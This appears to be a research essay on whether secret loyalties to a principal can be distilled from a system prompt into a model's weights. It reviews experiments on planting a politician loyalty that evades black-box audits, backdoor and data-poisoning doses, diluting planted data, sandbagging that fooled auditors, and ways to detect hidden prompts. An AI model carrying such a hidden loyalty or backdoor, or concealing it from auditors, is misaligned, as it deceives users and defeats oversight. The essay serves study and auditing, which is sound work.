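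One reply to the argument is that a capable model needs very little teaching. It already knows who a well-known senator is, what she wants and how a discreet supporter behaves, so training only has to link this knowledge to her name. Picking one name out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, and a few hundred conversations contain far more than that. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says that models probably understand a principal's goals well enough already, or soon will.

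Models can use such knowledge unprompted. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that in July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. Looking up Musk's views is closer to following a person than to repeating a fixed opinion, though deferring to someone's views is not the same as advancing his interests.

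The reply removes one obstacle, since a student need not learn the senator's interests from scratch. But a capable model also knows her party, her policies and what flattery sounds like, so the rival dispositions become easier to learn too. This knowledge widens the range of dispositions a student could infer from the same acts, but doesn't ensure that it infers loyalty.

Another reply is that models sometimes generalise beyond the acts they were trained on by adopting a character that would explain them. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on insecure code can make a model malicious in other areas too. A student trained on many small favours to the senator might likewise adopt the character of a loyal aide. Loyalty to one's makers may be particularly easy to learn this way because, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out, it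 is a common trait in people and fictional characters.

This reply weakens the claim that training favours no particular disposition, but a developer would still have little control over which disposition results. The models trained on insecure code did not become loyal to anyone. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's leader and gets one that supports authoritarian governments in general. This model has also generalised to a character, but not one with the principal the attacker intended.

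A student might also acquire only part of a loyalty. *Loyal Agents*, which studies openly loyal agents, notes that an agent must judge whose interests it represents and who is authorized to see which information. The paper finds reason to treat loyalty as several separate ways of controlling information rather than one tendency. If the same is true of loyalty to the senator, a distilled model could reliably keep her secrets but fail to notice when a routine request affects her.

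### Loyalty to one politician

The closest direct measurement is from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise to behave as ordinary assistants.

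The training conversations included contrasting examples, in which the assistant refused. Some involved the right politician but lacked the condition. In others, a user with extreme views supported a different politician. Lamerton and Roger also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without contrasting examples to see what effect the examples had.

They tested the models on conversations written by a model that had not helped produce the training data. The conversations were about users whose traits and writing styles were new to the trained models. The table gives the share of conversations in which the behaviour appeared.

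| Model | Condition met, right politician | Condition absent | Different politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7B, no contrasting examples | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

Lamerton and Roger express the last column as selectivity for the principal, which was 99–100% with contrasting examples and 81% without them. The rates in the first column are uncertain by about six or seven points either way, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between the sizes. On ordinary chats, each of the four models stayed within 0.006 nats of its starting model on average, so the change was almost undetectable from that average.

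The model trained without contrasting examples learned something broader than loyalty to one person. Its behaviour spread mainly to politicians who resembled the principal. It appeared in 9 of 17 conversations for one such politician, and in none of 11 for another who was less similar. The counts are small, and a manual check suggests that the judge model flagged the behaviour too often, so the true overall rate may be closer to 13% than 19%. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if the model had learned to favour a type of politician.

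The model behind the 22% in the middle column made an even more revealing error. It showed the behaviour in only 5 of 100 conversations where users had no extreme views, but in 39 of 100 where users had extreme views hostile to the politician. Lamerton and Roger conclude that it had learned to respond to extreme content about the politician, whether or not this would benefit the politician. The judge's instructions were to count only encouragement that served the politician, so some of the 39 may be cases where the model turned a hostile user in the politician's favour. But if Lamerton and Roger are right, the model had not learned that the behaviour was meant to benefit the politician, and nothing in its training conversations had contradicted the mistake.

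The contrasting examples, which served as distinguishing situations, nearly eliminated these errors. This supports the premise that many dispositions fit the same acts, and shows that suitable training can rule some of them out. However, each contrast rules out only the dispositions it tests. A refusal to help another politician's supporters teaches the model whom to favour, but not how to help the politician in other ways.

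*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites this study as evidence that trained loyalties behave as intended and that misgeneralisation may not hinder an attacker much. The figures support that reading for the models trained with contrasting examples, on inputs fairly similar to their training data, but not for the model trained without such examples. The other models also became less reliable further from their training data. When an automated auditor that knew the whole loyalty held its own conversations with them, the behaviour appeared in 40% of cases at 1.5B, 50% at 7B and 40% at 32B, with 20 conversations for each. An earlier forum version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reported 85–93% for the same sizes on held-out conversations from the training distribution. The models' selectivity also differed between the two versions, so distance from the training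 data may not explain the whole drop.

The largest model did no better than one about a twentieth of its size, though it should have done best if knowledge of the principal were the bottleneck. This is not strong evidence that knowledge is unimportant, because the training data showed the desired act and left the models little to work out. The forum version reports that the smaller models gave harmful help so broadly that it was hard to attribute to loyalty, while the 32B model's answers were more clearly tied to the politician. In the automated auditor's conversations, an untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, more often than the trained one.

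These errors matter both to someone planting a loyalty and to someone looking for one. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that an attacker succeeds only if the model acquires the intended goal, whereas a defender loses if it acquires any hidden harmful goal. Both therefore lose if the model acquires a harmful goal the attacker didn't intend. Like an honest developer, an attacker who sees a distilled model behave as intended in testing can't be sure that it has the intended goal.

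### What the auditors found

Lamerton and Roger also tried to detect the loyalty by questioning and prompting the models, without access to their weights. They varied how much the auditor knew and checked every apparent success by hand. Each rate below comes from 150 answers.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
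| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The auditor found nothing until it knew the politician's name, and even then success rates stayed low. Zero successes in 150 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. When the auditor knew the politician but not the condition, direct questions succeeded in 10–17% of answers from these three models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that direct questioning never worked, which matches the forum version of the study, where the tests were smaller.

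The failure of Lamerton and Roger's models to confess does not show that they were secretly pursuing the politician's interests. Prasanna and colleagues point out that models trained on transcripts of a behaviour rarely describe it when asked, even before any training to hide it, whereas models trained on documents about the behaviour describe it readily. Lamerton and Roger's models learned from conversations, so they may have acquired the response without any usable knowledge of having it.

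Because knowing the principal's name helps, an auditor could search by testing a list of likely principals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 principals deserve high priority, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. The auditor would have to test each name under the conditions that might activate the loyalty. With 25 names, 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the search takes 10,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even over a moderately broad set.

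### The missing experiment

This study leaves the central question about context distillation open for two reasons. First, other models wrote its training conversations, so no prompted copy of Qwen served as the teacher, and it is unknown whether such a copy would have shown the behaviour more or less than 70% of the time. Second, the loyalty involved only one kind of act. The forum version places the models between backdoors and full loyalties because their acts were "pre-defined rather than freely chosen". The models had to recognise when to act and for whom, but they did not have to decide how. In a separate run, Qwen-2.5 7B learned a fixed-trigger backdoor from far fewer examples, which suggests that even this narrow loyalty was harder to learn than a link between two phrases.

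A direct test would start with a model whose system prompt tells it to advance a principal's interests. The principal could be an invented company whose interests are described in the prompt, to avoid producing a politically partisan model. A second version should use a company the model already knows, because the argument from prior knowledge applies only in that case. The researchers would distill the prompted model on some kinds of task, such as product comparisons and letters, and keep others, such as news summaries and scheduling, out of training. They would also distill a control student from a neutral prompt to measure how much of any bias came from the training procedure itself.

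They would then give the starting model, the prompted model and the distilled model the same new tasks. For each task they would swap the principal's name with a comparable one and record how often the answer tilted towards the principal. If S, P and D are the rates for the starting, prompted and distilled models, the share of the prompt's effect that survived is

R = (D − S) / (P − S).

Suppose S is 10% and P is 80% on every kind of task. If a distilled model had a tilt of 75% on the trained kinds and 30% on new ones, its R would be 93% and 29% respectively. It would have copied the acts much better than the goal. If R were about as high on the new kinds as on the trained ones, the simplest explanation would be that something like the goal had transferred, even if nobody could find it in the weights.

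Some of the new tasks should be ones where praising the product harms the principal instead of helping, such as the recall of a faulty product. A student that has learned only a habit will keep recommending the product, and R will fall below zero if it does so more often than the starting model. This is a concern because in Liu and colleagues' policy experiments, the fine-tuned model completed none of the tasks once they had overridden some of its rules.

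The experiment should also compare training on sampled answers with training on full probabilities, and include a version that keeps the teacher's written reasoning. If only the student that saw the reasoning succeeded on new tasks, it probably learned the goal from that text. If the student trained on probabilities succeeded without the reasoning, that would show that students can learn loyalties from more than visible acts, as they can simpler preferences. With 200 conversations for each kind of task, rates of 30% and 75% would be easy to tell apart, but a five-point gap would be hard to detect. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still lists as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that chooses its own acts on a principal's behalf.

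## How much data it takes

Published studies used from about 1,500 to more than 60,000 training examples, but they count different things as examples, and most did not test how few would work.

### What to count

The amount of data can mean the number of distinct prompts, sampled answers, tokens, or exposures (each use of an example in training, including repeats), and these counts can differ. Lamerton and Roger, for example, planted a loyalty using a dataset of 60,237 distinct conversations. Training went through the dataset about 1.35 times, which makes about 81,300 exposures. It updated the weights after every eight conversations, for a total of roughly 10,200 training steps.

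How the loyalty compares with simpler behaviours depends on whether we count conversations or training steps. The Fanta student of Talaei and colleagues generated 64 answers at each of 36 steps, or 2,304 in all. Training the loyalty took 26 times that many conversations, but about 280 times as many steps.

The same number of answers can also contain very different numbers of tokens. Ye and colleagues trained on up to 6,400 answers both for system prompts and for lessons about mathematics. They capped each answer at 512 tokens for system prompts and 16,384 for mathematics, so 6,400 answers could contain up to 3.3 million tokens for the former and 105 million for the latter.

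Repeating examples does not fully replace adding new ones. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on number sequences, students with all their weights trained acquired a preference strongly only when they trained on many more distinct sequences.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, give a reason to count training steps as well as examples. They resumed the pretraining of a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. The model needed more planted examples in total when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of successive weight updates. A thousand examples are spread over 200 updates when each batch contains five of them, but over only 20 updates when each contains fifty.

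### The published quantities

The table shows the arithmetic for six cases. The owl and Fanta figures come from Talaei and colleagues, and the task-prompt figures come from Ye and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the AuditBench behaviours, and the loyalty case comes from Lamerton and Roger.

| Behaviour | Training examples | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for owls | 24 × 64 = 1,536 answers | 24 |
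| Preference for Fanta | 36 × 64 = 2,304 answers | 36 |
| Medical or safety system prompt | 50 × 128 = 6,400 answers | 50 |
| AuditBench behaviour, from conversations | 3,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 conversations | 6,000 / 8 = 750 |
| AuditBench behaviour, from documents | 40,000 documents | 40,000 / 8 = 5,000 |
| Loyalty to one politician | 60,237 conversations | 60,237 × 1.35 / 8 ≈ 10,200 |

The amounts the researchers used may be well above what was necessary. Ye and colleagues reported the best versions from within each run, so 6,400 is a maximum. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same quantities for all 14 behaviours, from constant flattery to a slight preference for Russia's interests, so their figures don't show which behaviours were harder to instil. Talaei and colleagues took their Fanta student from a point in training when it named the soda in only half of its answers.

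The examples also differ in how much a model can learn from each. The owl, Fanta and task-prompt students learned from a teacher's probabilities at every token, while the others learned from text alone. Half of the AuditBench conversations are ordinary chats, included to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Even the 3,000 "demonstrations" include borderline situations where the behaviour should not appear. Many conversations in the loyalty dataset also show the assistant refusing. The studies used models of different sizes, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and different measures of success, such as naming a soda or answering medical questions correctly.

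A twofold or threefold difference between rows therefore means very little. The gap between 24 steps and 10,200 is harder to dismiss, though some of it comes from using the teacher's probabilities and larger batches.

### Whether on-policy training needs less

Talaei and colleagues first tried off-policy distillation, which trained the student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. They found the on-policy method "substantially more sample-efficient" at instilling a preference, but gave no figures for the difference. Ye and colleagues' on-policy students generally scored higher than their off-policy ones, but this is weaker evidence of sample efficiency because final scores don't show how many samples each method needs to reach the same score.

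There are theoretical reasons to expect a saving. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) recalls a result from 2011 that the errors of a learner imitating fixed demonstrations accumulate rapidly once it drifts away from them. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) derives bounds for a related case, a model that acts over a series of episodes and bases each decision on its history so far. If training leaves an error of at most ε on the demonstrator's histories, the bound for episode k is kε. Over K episodes the bounds add up to

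ε(1 + 2 + … + K) = εK(K + 1)/2.

For a model trained on its own histories, the total grows only in proportion to K. With ε at 0.01 and ten episodes, the offline bound is 0.55, compared with 0.10 if the error stays at ε throughout. Errors can accumulate in a similar way within a long answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. But these are worst cases, and in an answer consisting of one brand name, errors have few tokens over which to accumulate.

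The advantage can also reverse. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in 128 attempts, then trained it on 100 problems from each group. The teacher was the same model with helpful information in its context. On-policy distillation did better on problems the student already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it had never solved, off-policy distillation helped substantially, while on-policy distillation barely helped, even with continued training. The student may still have been able to solve these problems very rarely, since zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

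Their explanation is that the teacher can only give feedback on what the student writes, so the early tokens of an answer have to become likely before the later ones get much training. Suppose the right answer is four tokens long, and the student has a one-in-ten chance of getting each token right when the earlier ones are right. It will get the first three right in about one answer out of a thousand. In 2,304 answers, it would get feedback on the fourth token after three correct ones only about twice.

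Hao and colleagues tested this with invented facts whose answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. Off-policy students learned all four lengths quickly, but on-policy students began to learn the shortest answers first and the longest last. Their 32-token answers were still behind after 200 passes through the data. As a compromise, Hao and colleagues had the student begin an answer and the teacher rewrite only the part where it went wrong.

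The owl and Fanta experiments avoid this difficulty because a student asked to continue a list of numbers can already write such lists, and only has to learn small shifts in their probabilities. The difficulty would remain for some acts of loyalty, such as when the prompted model adds an unrequested paragraph reminding a wavering donor of a deadline. A student that never begins such a paragraph gets no practice at finishing one. The sample efficiency that Talaei and colleagues observed for a one-word preference may therefore not extend to loyalty.

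### A trigger phrase and a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger measured how quickly a model learns a much simpler behaviour than the loyalty. They used the same fine-tuning method to teach Qwen-2.5 7B to answer one fixed phrase with one fixed sentence of affection for the politician. The share of correct responses rose sharply between 640 and 832 samples and reached 100% by 896.

The model needed many more samples to learn when not to give the response. At around 1,024 samples, it also produced the sentence for 21% of inputs that did not contain the phrase, and this rate did not fall to 1% until 16,000 samples. Getting the backdoor to work every time took fewer than 900 samples, but getting it to also almost never misfire took up to 18 times as many.

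The loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations after training on the full dataset of roughly 60,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger say that the loyalty required all of this data, and they attribute the difference from the backdoor to the complexity of the loyal behaviour. Their evidence doesn't show that the full dataset was necessary, because they plot a learning curve for the backdoor but not for the loyalty. Their figures don't rule out that the loyalty reached 70% after 20,000 conversations and stayed there.

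The second claim is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate that cause from other differences between the two behaviours. To act on the loyalty, the model had to judge a whole conversation, while for the backdoor it only had to recognise a phrase. The loyal response also went against the starting model's safety training, while the backdoor's response was a harmless sentence of affection.

AuditBench gives some reason to think that instilling a loyalty can take far less data. Sheshadri and colleagues used 6,000 conversations, a tenth of the size of Lamerton and Roger's dataset, to make Llama 3.3 70B favour Russia's interests in policy discussions more than it did before this training. The comparison is loose, since Llama 3.3 70B is more than twice the size of Lamerton and Roger's largest model and a tilt in policy discussions is much milder than incitement.

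### Diluting the planted examples

Someone who plants a loyalty in a company's training data would usually control only a small part of it. Lamerton and Roger therefore mixed planted conversations with ordinary chats and trained three more models with 7 billion weights each. They kept exposures to planted examples at about 48,000 and increased the number of ordinary chats. The last column of the table gives the results when an automated auditor, given a full description of the loyalty, wrote its own conversations.

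| Planted share | Total exposures | Loyalty appeared in test conversations | Loyalty appeared in the auditor's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 48,000 / 0.125 = 384,000 | 61.5% | 0 of 20 |
| 6.25% | 48,000 / 0.0625 = 768,000 | 64.5% | 3 of 20 |
| 3.125% | 48,000 / 0.03125 = 1,536,000 | 55.5% | 0 of 20 |

In the test conversations, the loyalty weakened little or not at all when the ordinary data increased fourfold. Lamerton and Roger attribute the differences to chance, but the drop from 64.5% to 55.5% is nearly twice its standard error, so the loyalty may have declined modestly at the lowest share.

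This experiment tested the effect of diluting the planted examples, while the number of exposures to them stayed about the same for every model. The results therefore do not show whether 24,000 exposures, or 5,000, would have been enough. A researcher could test this by keeping the ordinary chats constant and gradually reducing the planted conversations until the loyalty stopped appearing.

Dilution may still have had drawbacks. The auditor elicited the behaviour in 10 of 20 conversations with the undiluted 7B model, but in only 3 of 60 with the three diluted models. A loyalty that rarely appears outside conversations resembling its training data is of limited use to its principal. The diluted models also moved about five times as far from the starting model on ordinary chats as the undiluted model did, at 0.021–0.024 nats, probably because most of their training text was ordinary chats written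 by another model.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues had already found, on a much larger scale, that dilution matters little for a simple backdoor. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and scattered planted documents through the training text. Each document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it reads the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

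The 250 planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the necessary share had been constant, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of planted examples again mattered, while the amount of clean data made little difference.

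The 250-document result does not show that 250 documents can make a model loyal. All 250 taught the same link between one phrase and one kind of output, and any gibberish counted as success, whereas a broad loyalty has no fixed trigger or response. Souly and colleagues also tested the gibberish backdoor after pretraining but before any training as an assistant. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A loyalty planted in pretraining would have to survive much more training before the model reached users.

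The number of planted examples probably matters more than their share of the data here too. Lamerton and Roger's dilution experiment supports this for a narrow loyalty, at least in conversations similar to the data used to train it. A large training set alone is therefore poor protection against planted examples.

### Prompt length, conditions and acts

The amount of data needed may depend on how many situations and actions a prompt implies rather than on its length, which would explain these figures. A 272-token description of an owl only leads the model to give one word in answer to one kind of question. An instruction to advance a senator's interests takes a single line but affects a great many situations.

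Talaei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about prompt length. Their long description of the owl produced nearly as strong a preference as the one-sentence version. But they do not say how many steps each prompt took, so the longer one may have needed more.

With the amount of training data fixed, Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned policy model fell much further short of the prompted model on nested rules than on simple ones. The trigger-phrase backdoor shows that even a single condition can take far more data to learn than the response it controls. These two results, together with the gap between the backdoor and the loyalty, make the hypothesis more likely than not. The hypothesis needs one amendment for on-policy training, where the length of the act also matters if the student never begins it unprompted.

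The hypothesis doesn't specify how fast the number of examples needed should grow. Suppose the senator's interests are at stake in 20 kinds of situation. A student that learns a separate habit for each kind, with 250 examples per habit, would need 5,000 examples. A student that learned the goal from the first few kinds would need few or none for the rest. Researchers could therefore add kinds of situation one at a time and record how many examples each new one takes. If the number stayed at 250, the student would be learning separate habits, but if it fell towards zero, that would be evidence that the student had learned something like loyalty.

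## Telling a distilled model from a prompted one

Suppose an assistant recommends Fanta whenever a user asks about sodas. The cause might be a sentence in a system prompt that users can't see, or a preference in the weights. The difference matters to whoever has to fix it, because a preference in the weights is present in every other product that uses the model.

### A student that matches its teacher on every input

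Imagine a distilled model that copies the prompted one perfectly. For every conversation x and every possible answer y,

p_θ(y|x) = p₀(y|C,x).

An auditor who can only send messages and read replies can't tell these two systems apart. Seeing the output probabilities doesn't help, because they are equal too. If the auditor asks for the prompt, the student will recite whatever the teacher recites, although it has no prompt in its context. If the teacher drops its preference when a user tells it to ignore its instructions, the student will too. If the auditor opens a conversation with the original prompt, C, both systems will act exactly as the starting model does with two copies of the prompt, because this is just another input x.

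An auditor can still tell a distilled model from a prompted one by examining the text placed before the conversation, the model's weights, its activations or its training records, rather than its replies.

Real students copy their teachers less faithfully than this, as the comparisons of distilled and prompted models showed. A test based on replies alone therefore tells a distilled model from a prompted one by finding a case where the student failed to copy its teacher, and better distillation leaves fewer such cases.

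### Access to the weights

An auditor who has the weights and controls the whole context can run the model without a system prompt. If it still recommends Fanta, the preference is in the weights. Running the starting model the same way shows whether the original developer or later training added the preference. If the files are identical to those of the published starting model, nobody has distilled anything into them since publication, and any partiality that the bare starting model lacks must come from the context or from other software around the model. A difference between the files doesn't prove distillation, because harmless fine-tuning also changes weights.

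This comparison can mislead because some software inserts a default system prompt when nobody supplies one, and a trained preference can depend on that prompt, as the preference for wolves did in Nief and colleagues' Qwen student. An auditor who deleted the default prompt and saw the preference shrink might wrongly conclude that the prompt, rather than training, had produced it. The auditor can avoid this mistake by running both sets of weights with and without the default prompt.

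The weights are much less useful without the starting model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging (performing below their ability on tests). The auditors had the weights, saw every system prompt and could change any input. The rules forbade them to work out which models the five came from, because comparing scores with the originals would have exposed the sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They were confident that only one model was fit to deploy, and that model was a sandbagger. After another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models, they had classified two of the five correctly.

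Comparing activations is another test, and it can work even when the two models give identical replies. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared activations with and without a system prompt in 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and found that prompts alter some layers more than others. A distilled model has no prompt to process, so it may produce the same reply through different internal computations. However, an auditor who can read activations can usually also delete the prompt, which is a simpler test.

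### The 920-token calculation

An auditor who knows exactly how both candidates behave needs surprisingly little text. Suppose the auditor has a copy of the prompted model and a copy of the distilled one, and wants to know which of them wrote a certain answer. For each token, the auditor divides its probability under the distilled model by its probability under the prompted model, then multiplies all these ratios together. If the distilled model wrote the answer, the logarithm of the product grows on average by the KL divergence per token. At 0.005 nats per token, and starting from even odds, the auditor reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about

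ln(100) / 0.005 = 4.605 / 0.005 ≈ 920 tokens,

or roughly 700 words.

This is an average, and individual texts vary a good deal. When the gap is small and fairly evenly spread, the variance of the logarithm is about twice its mean. After 920 tokens, the mean is 4.6 and the standard deviation is therefore about 3, so roughly one text in fifteen will point to the wrong model. The auditor needs about 2,600 tokens for a 95% chance of reaching 100 to 1.

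The figure of 0.005 nats is based on Lamerton and Roger's models, which were between 0.0019 and 0.0052 nats from their starting models on ordinary chats. At 0.0019 nats, the average number of tokens needed rises to about 2,400. These distances are only a proxy for the distance between a distilled model and a prompted one, because they were measured from the starting model. The distance can be far larger on the subject of the partiality. If the prompted model names Fanta 90% of the time and the distilled model 50%, nine to thirteen one-word answers are enough on average to tell them apart.

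A more serious difficulty is that the auditor has to know both distributions, and someone investigating a hidden prompt doesn't usually have a copy of it. A list of possible prompts would help, and a long list doesn't require many more tokens than a short one. To favour one prompt by 100 to 1 over a million others combined, the evidence has to reach ln(10⁸), or 18.4 nats, which takes about 3,700 tokens if each alternative is also 0.005 nats per token away. But no list can cover every possible distilled model, and one of them might be much closer to the prompted model than 0.005 nats per token. An auditor can therefore use the calculation to tell two particular systems apart, but not to establish in general whether a partiality comes from a prompt or from the weights.

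### Monitoring probabilities and checking a declared model

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Comparing these probabilities takes far less text than comparing sampled words, because each position supplies several numbers instead of one word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and compares the average log probabilities of the most likely tokens over repeated requests. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for a test that uses only text.

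This test is good at detecting changes, but it doesn't identify their cause. Chauvin and colleagues count an altered system prompt among the changes it should detect, and they don't try to distinguish it from an altered model. An auditor could compare the dates of detected changes with a provider's published prompt history. A change on a day when the published prompt stayed the same would be worth investigating, but new hardware could also cause it. Even identical requests return slightly different probabilities, partly because servers process them in batches with other users' requests. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with any of the methods. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned probabilities.

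Verifying a provider's claim is easier than diagnosing an unknown system. If the provider says it runs a certain open model with a certain prompt, the auditor can run the same model and prompt and compare the outputs. *DiFR* (2025) points out that many different processes can produce text with the same statistics, but that nearly every token should agree when both sides use the same random seed. The auditor would then quickly detect a false claim unless the provider's model matched the declared one almost perfectly.

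### Text alone

An auditor who has neither probabilities nor copies of the candidates can still compare samples of text. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) develops tests for whether two systems draw their answers from the same distribution. Such tests easily miss small differences. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the chance of detecting that a provider had stored a smaller model's weights at reduced precision stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. Differences in the software that ran the models could also produce false results. Like the test of log probabilities, these tests can show only that the systems differ.

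The most obvious approach is to ask for the prompt, and it sometimes works. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT in several ways for the prompt behind its study mode and got the same text each time, which suggests that the model was copying the prompt rather than inventing one. The following month, he asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying it. The model gave the right date, even when he supplied his own system prompt. A model's weights don't change from day to day, so the date must have been in the context. The same reasoning applies to partiality. An assistant that promotes whichever soda is on sale this week is probably getting that information from its context.

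A failure to recite a prompt is much weaker evidence, because the prompt may tell the model to keep it secret. In July 2025 a user reported that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy refused to show its prompt, although Willison later noted that this may have been a display error. Distillation usually does little to teach a model the prompt's wording, and Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned policy model scored zero on questions about its own policy. But a developer can train recitation too. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) trained one token both to reproduce a prompt's text and to have the prompt's effect on behaviour.

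Another approach is to tell the model to stop playing its persona. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave three small models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic and malicious. A larger teacher model answered questions with a description of the persona in its prompt, and each student learned to prefer those answers to its own unprompted ones. The student then trained on its own reflections about its character and on conversations with itself. For comparison, the researchers produced the same personas with system prompts alone.

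They then asked the models 500 questions with added instructions to drop any role-play, in eight wordings, and trained a classifier to recognise the persona in each answer. The prompted models often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant. The trained models kept their personas more reliably on average, and those that had gone through both stages did so most reliably.

An auditor could take a preference that vanishes on request as a sign of a prompt, but the difference is partly due to wording. One instruction asks the model to be true to its real identity, and a model that has learned to be sarcastic by default may naturally comply by being sarcastic. The training also differed from context distillation, since the teacher was a different model and the loss rewarded a preference between two answers. With context distillation, a student trained on questions containing such instructions would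 see its teacher drop the role and learn to do the same. A developer could also write a system prompt that tells the model to stay in its role when asked to drop it.

Long conversations should in principle weaken a prompt more than a trained disposition, because the prompt becomes a smaller part of the context while the weights act on every token. But context can weaken distilled behaviour too. Maiya and colleagues let the original model answer a question, then had a trained model continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". Models that had gone through only the first stage of training often carried on in the original model's manner. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when every persona is recognisable, was 0.66 to 0.84 for these models and 0.86 to 0.95 for the fully trained ones. The test did not include prompted models, so it can't show which kind of behaviour fades faster. Operators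 can also repeat a prompt during the conversation. Willison describes a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex that automatically adds instructions at the end of a turn, and a partiality that an operator renewed this way would not fade.

### Putting the prompt back

Wang and colleagues found an unexpected difference between prompted and distilled models. They used on-policy distillation in 14 configurations, which combined six models with medical questions, a safety task, two text games and mathematics, and tested each distilled model with and without the original prompt. In eight configurations, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones, although a model that had absorbed the prompt should hardly react to it.

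The table gives their results for system prompts, in per cent. Of the questions the student answered correctly without the prompt, the last column gives the share it got wrong once the prompt was restored.

| Task and model | Prompted model | Student, no prompt | Student, prompt restored | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
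| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Medical, Qwen3 8B | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 3.7 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 7.5 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 75.7 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 7.4 |
| Safety, Qwen3 8B | 79.9 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 |

The effect is clearest in the smaller Llama model. Before distillation, the prompt raised its accuracy on medical questions from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the prompt lowered it from 74.8% to 65.3%. Several of the other drops are only one or two points, which could be chance on about 500 questions, and Wang and colleagues trained each student only once.

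Some of the largest effects came from the games. In one configuration of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the student won 51.0% of games without the prompt and 32.8% with it. The share of wins lost is harder to interpret here because the models played each game only once in each condition and chose their moves partly at random, so chance alone could turn a win into a loss.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which compares the student with its teacher only when the student has no prompt. Nothing in the loss controls what the student does with the prompt in front of it. Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds the term

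β · KL( p_θ(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|C,x) ),

which penalises the student for changing its answers when the prompt appears. The training treats the unprompted answer as a fixed reference, so this term pulls the prompted answer towards it and not the other way round. The remedy reduced the share of correct answers lost in 12 of the 14 configurations, by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all of them. The smaller Llama model then scored 74.7% on medical questions without the prompt and 75.3% with it. In the two exceptions, the restored prompt had still been helping the student.

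An auditor might be able to use this as a test by giving the system the suspected prompt and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse. A system that already has the prompt would receive a second copy, which might change little, while a distilled model might behave worse.

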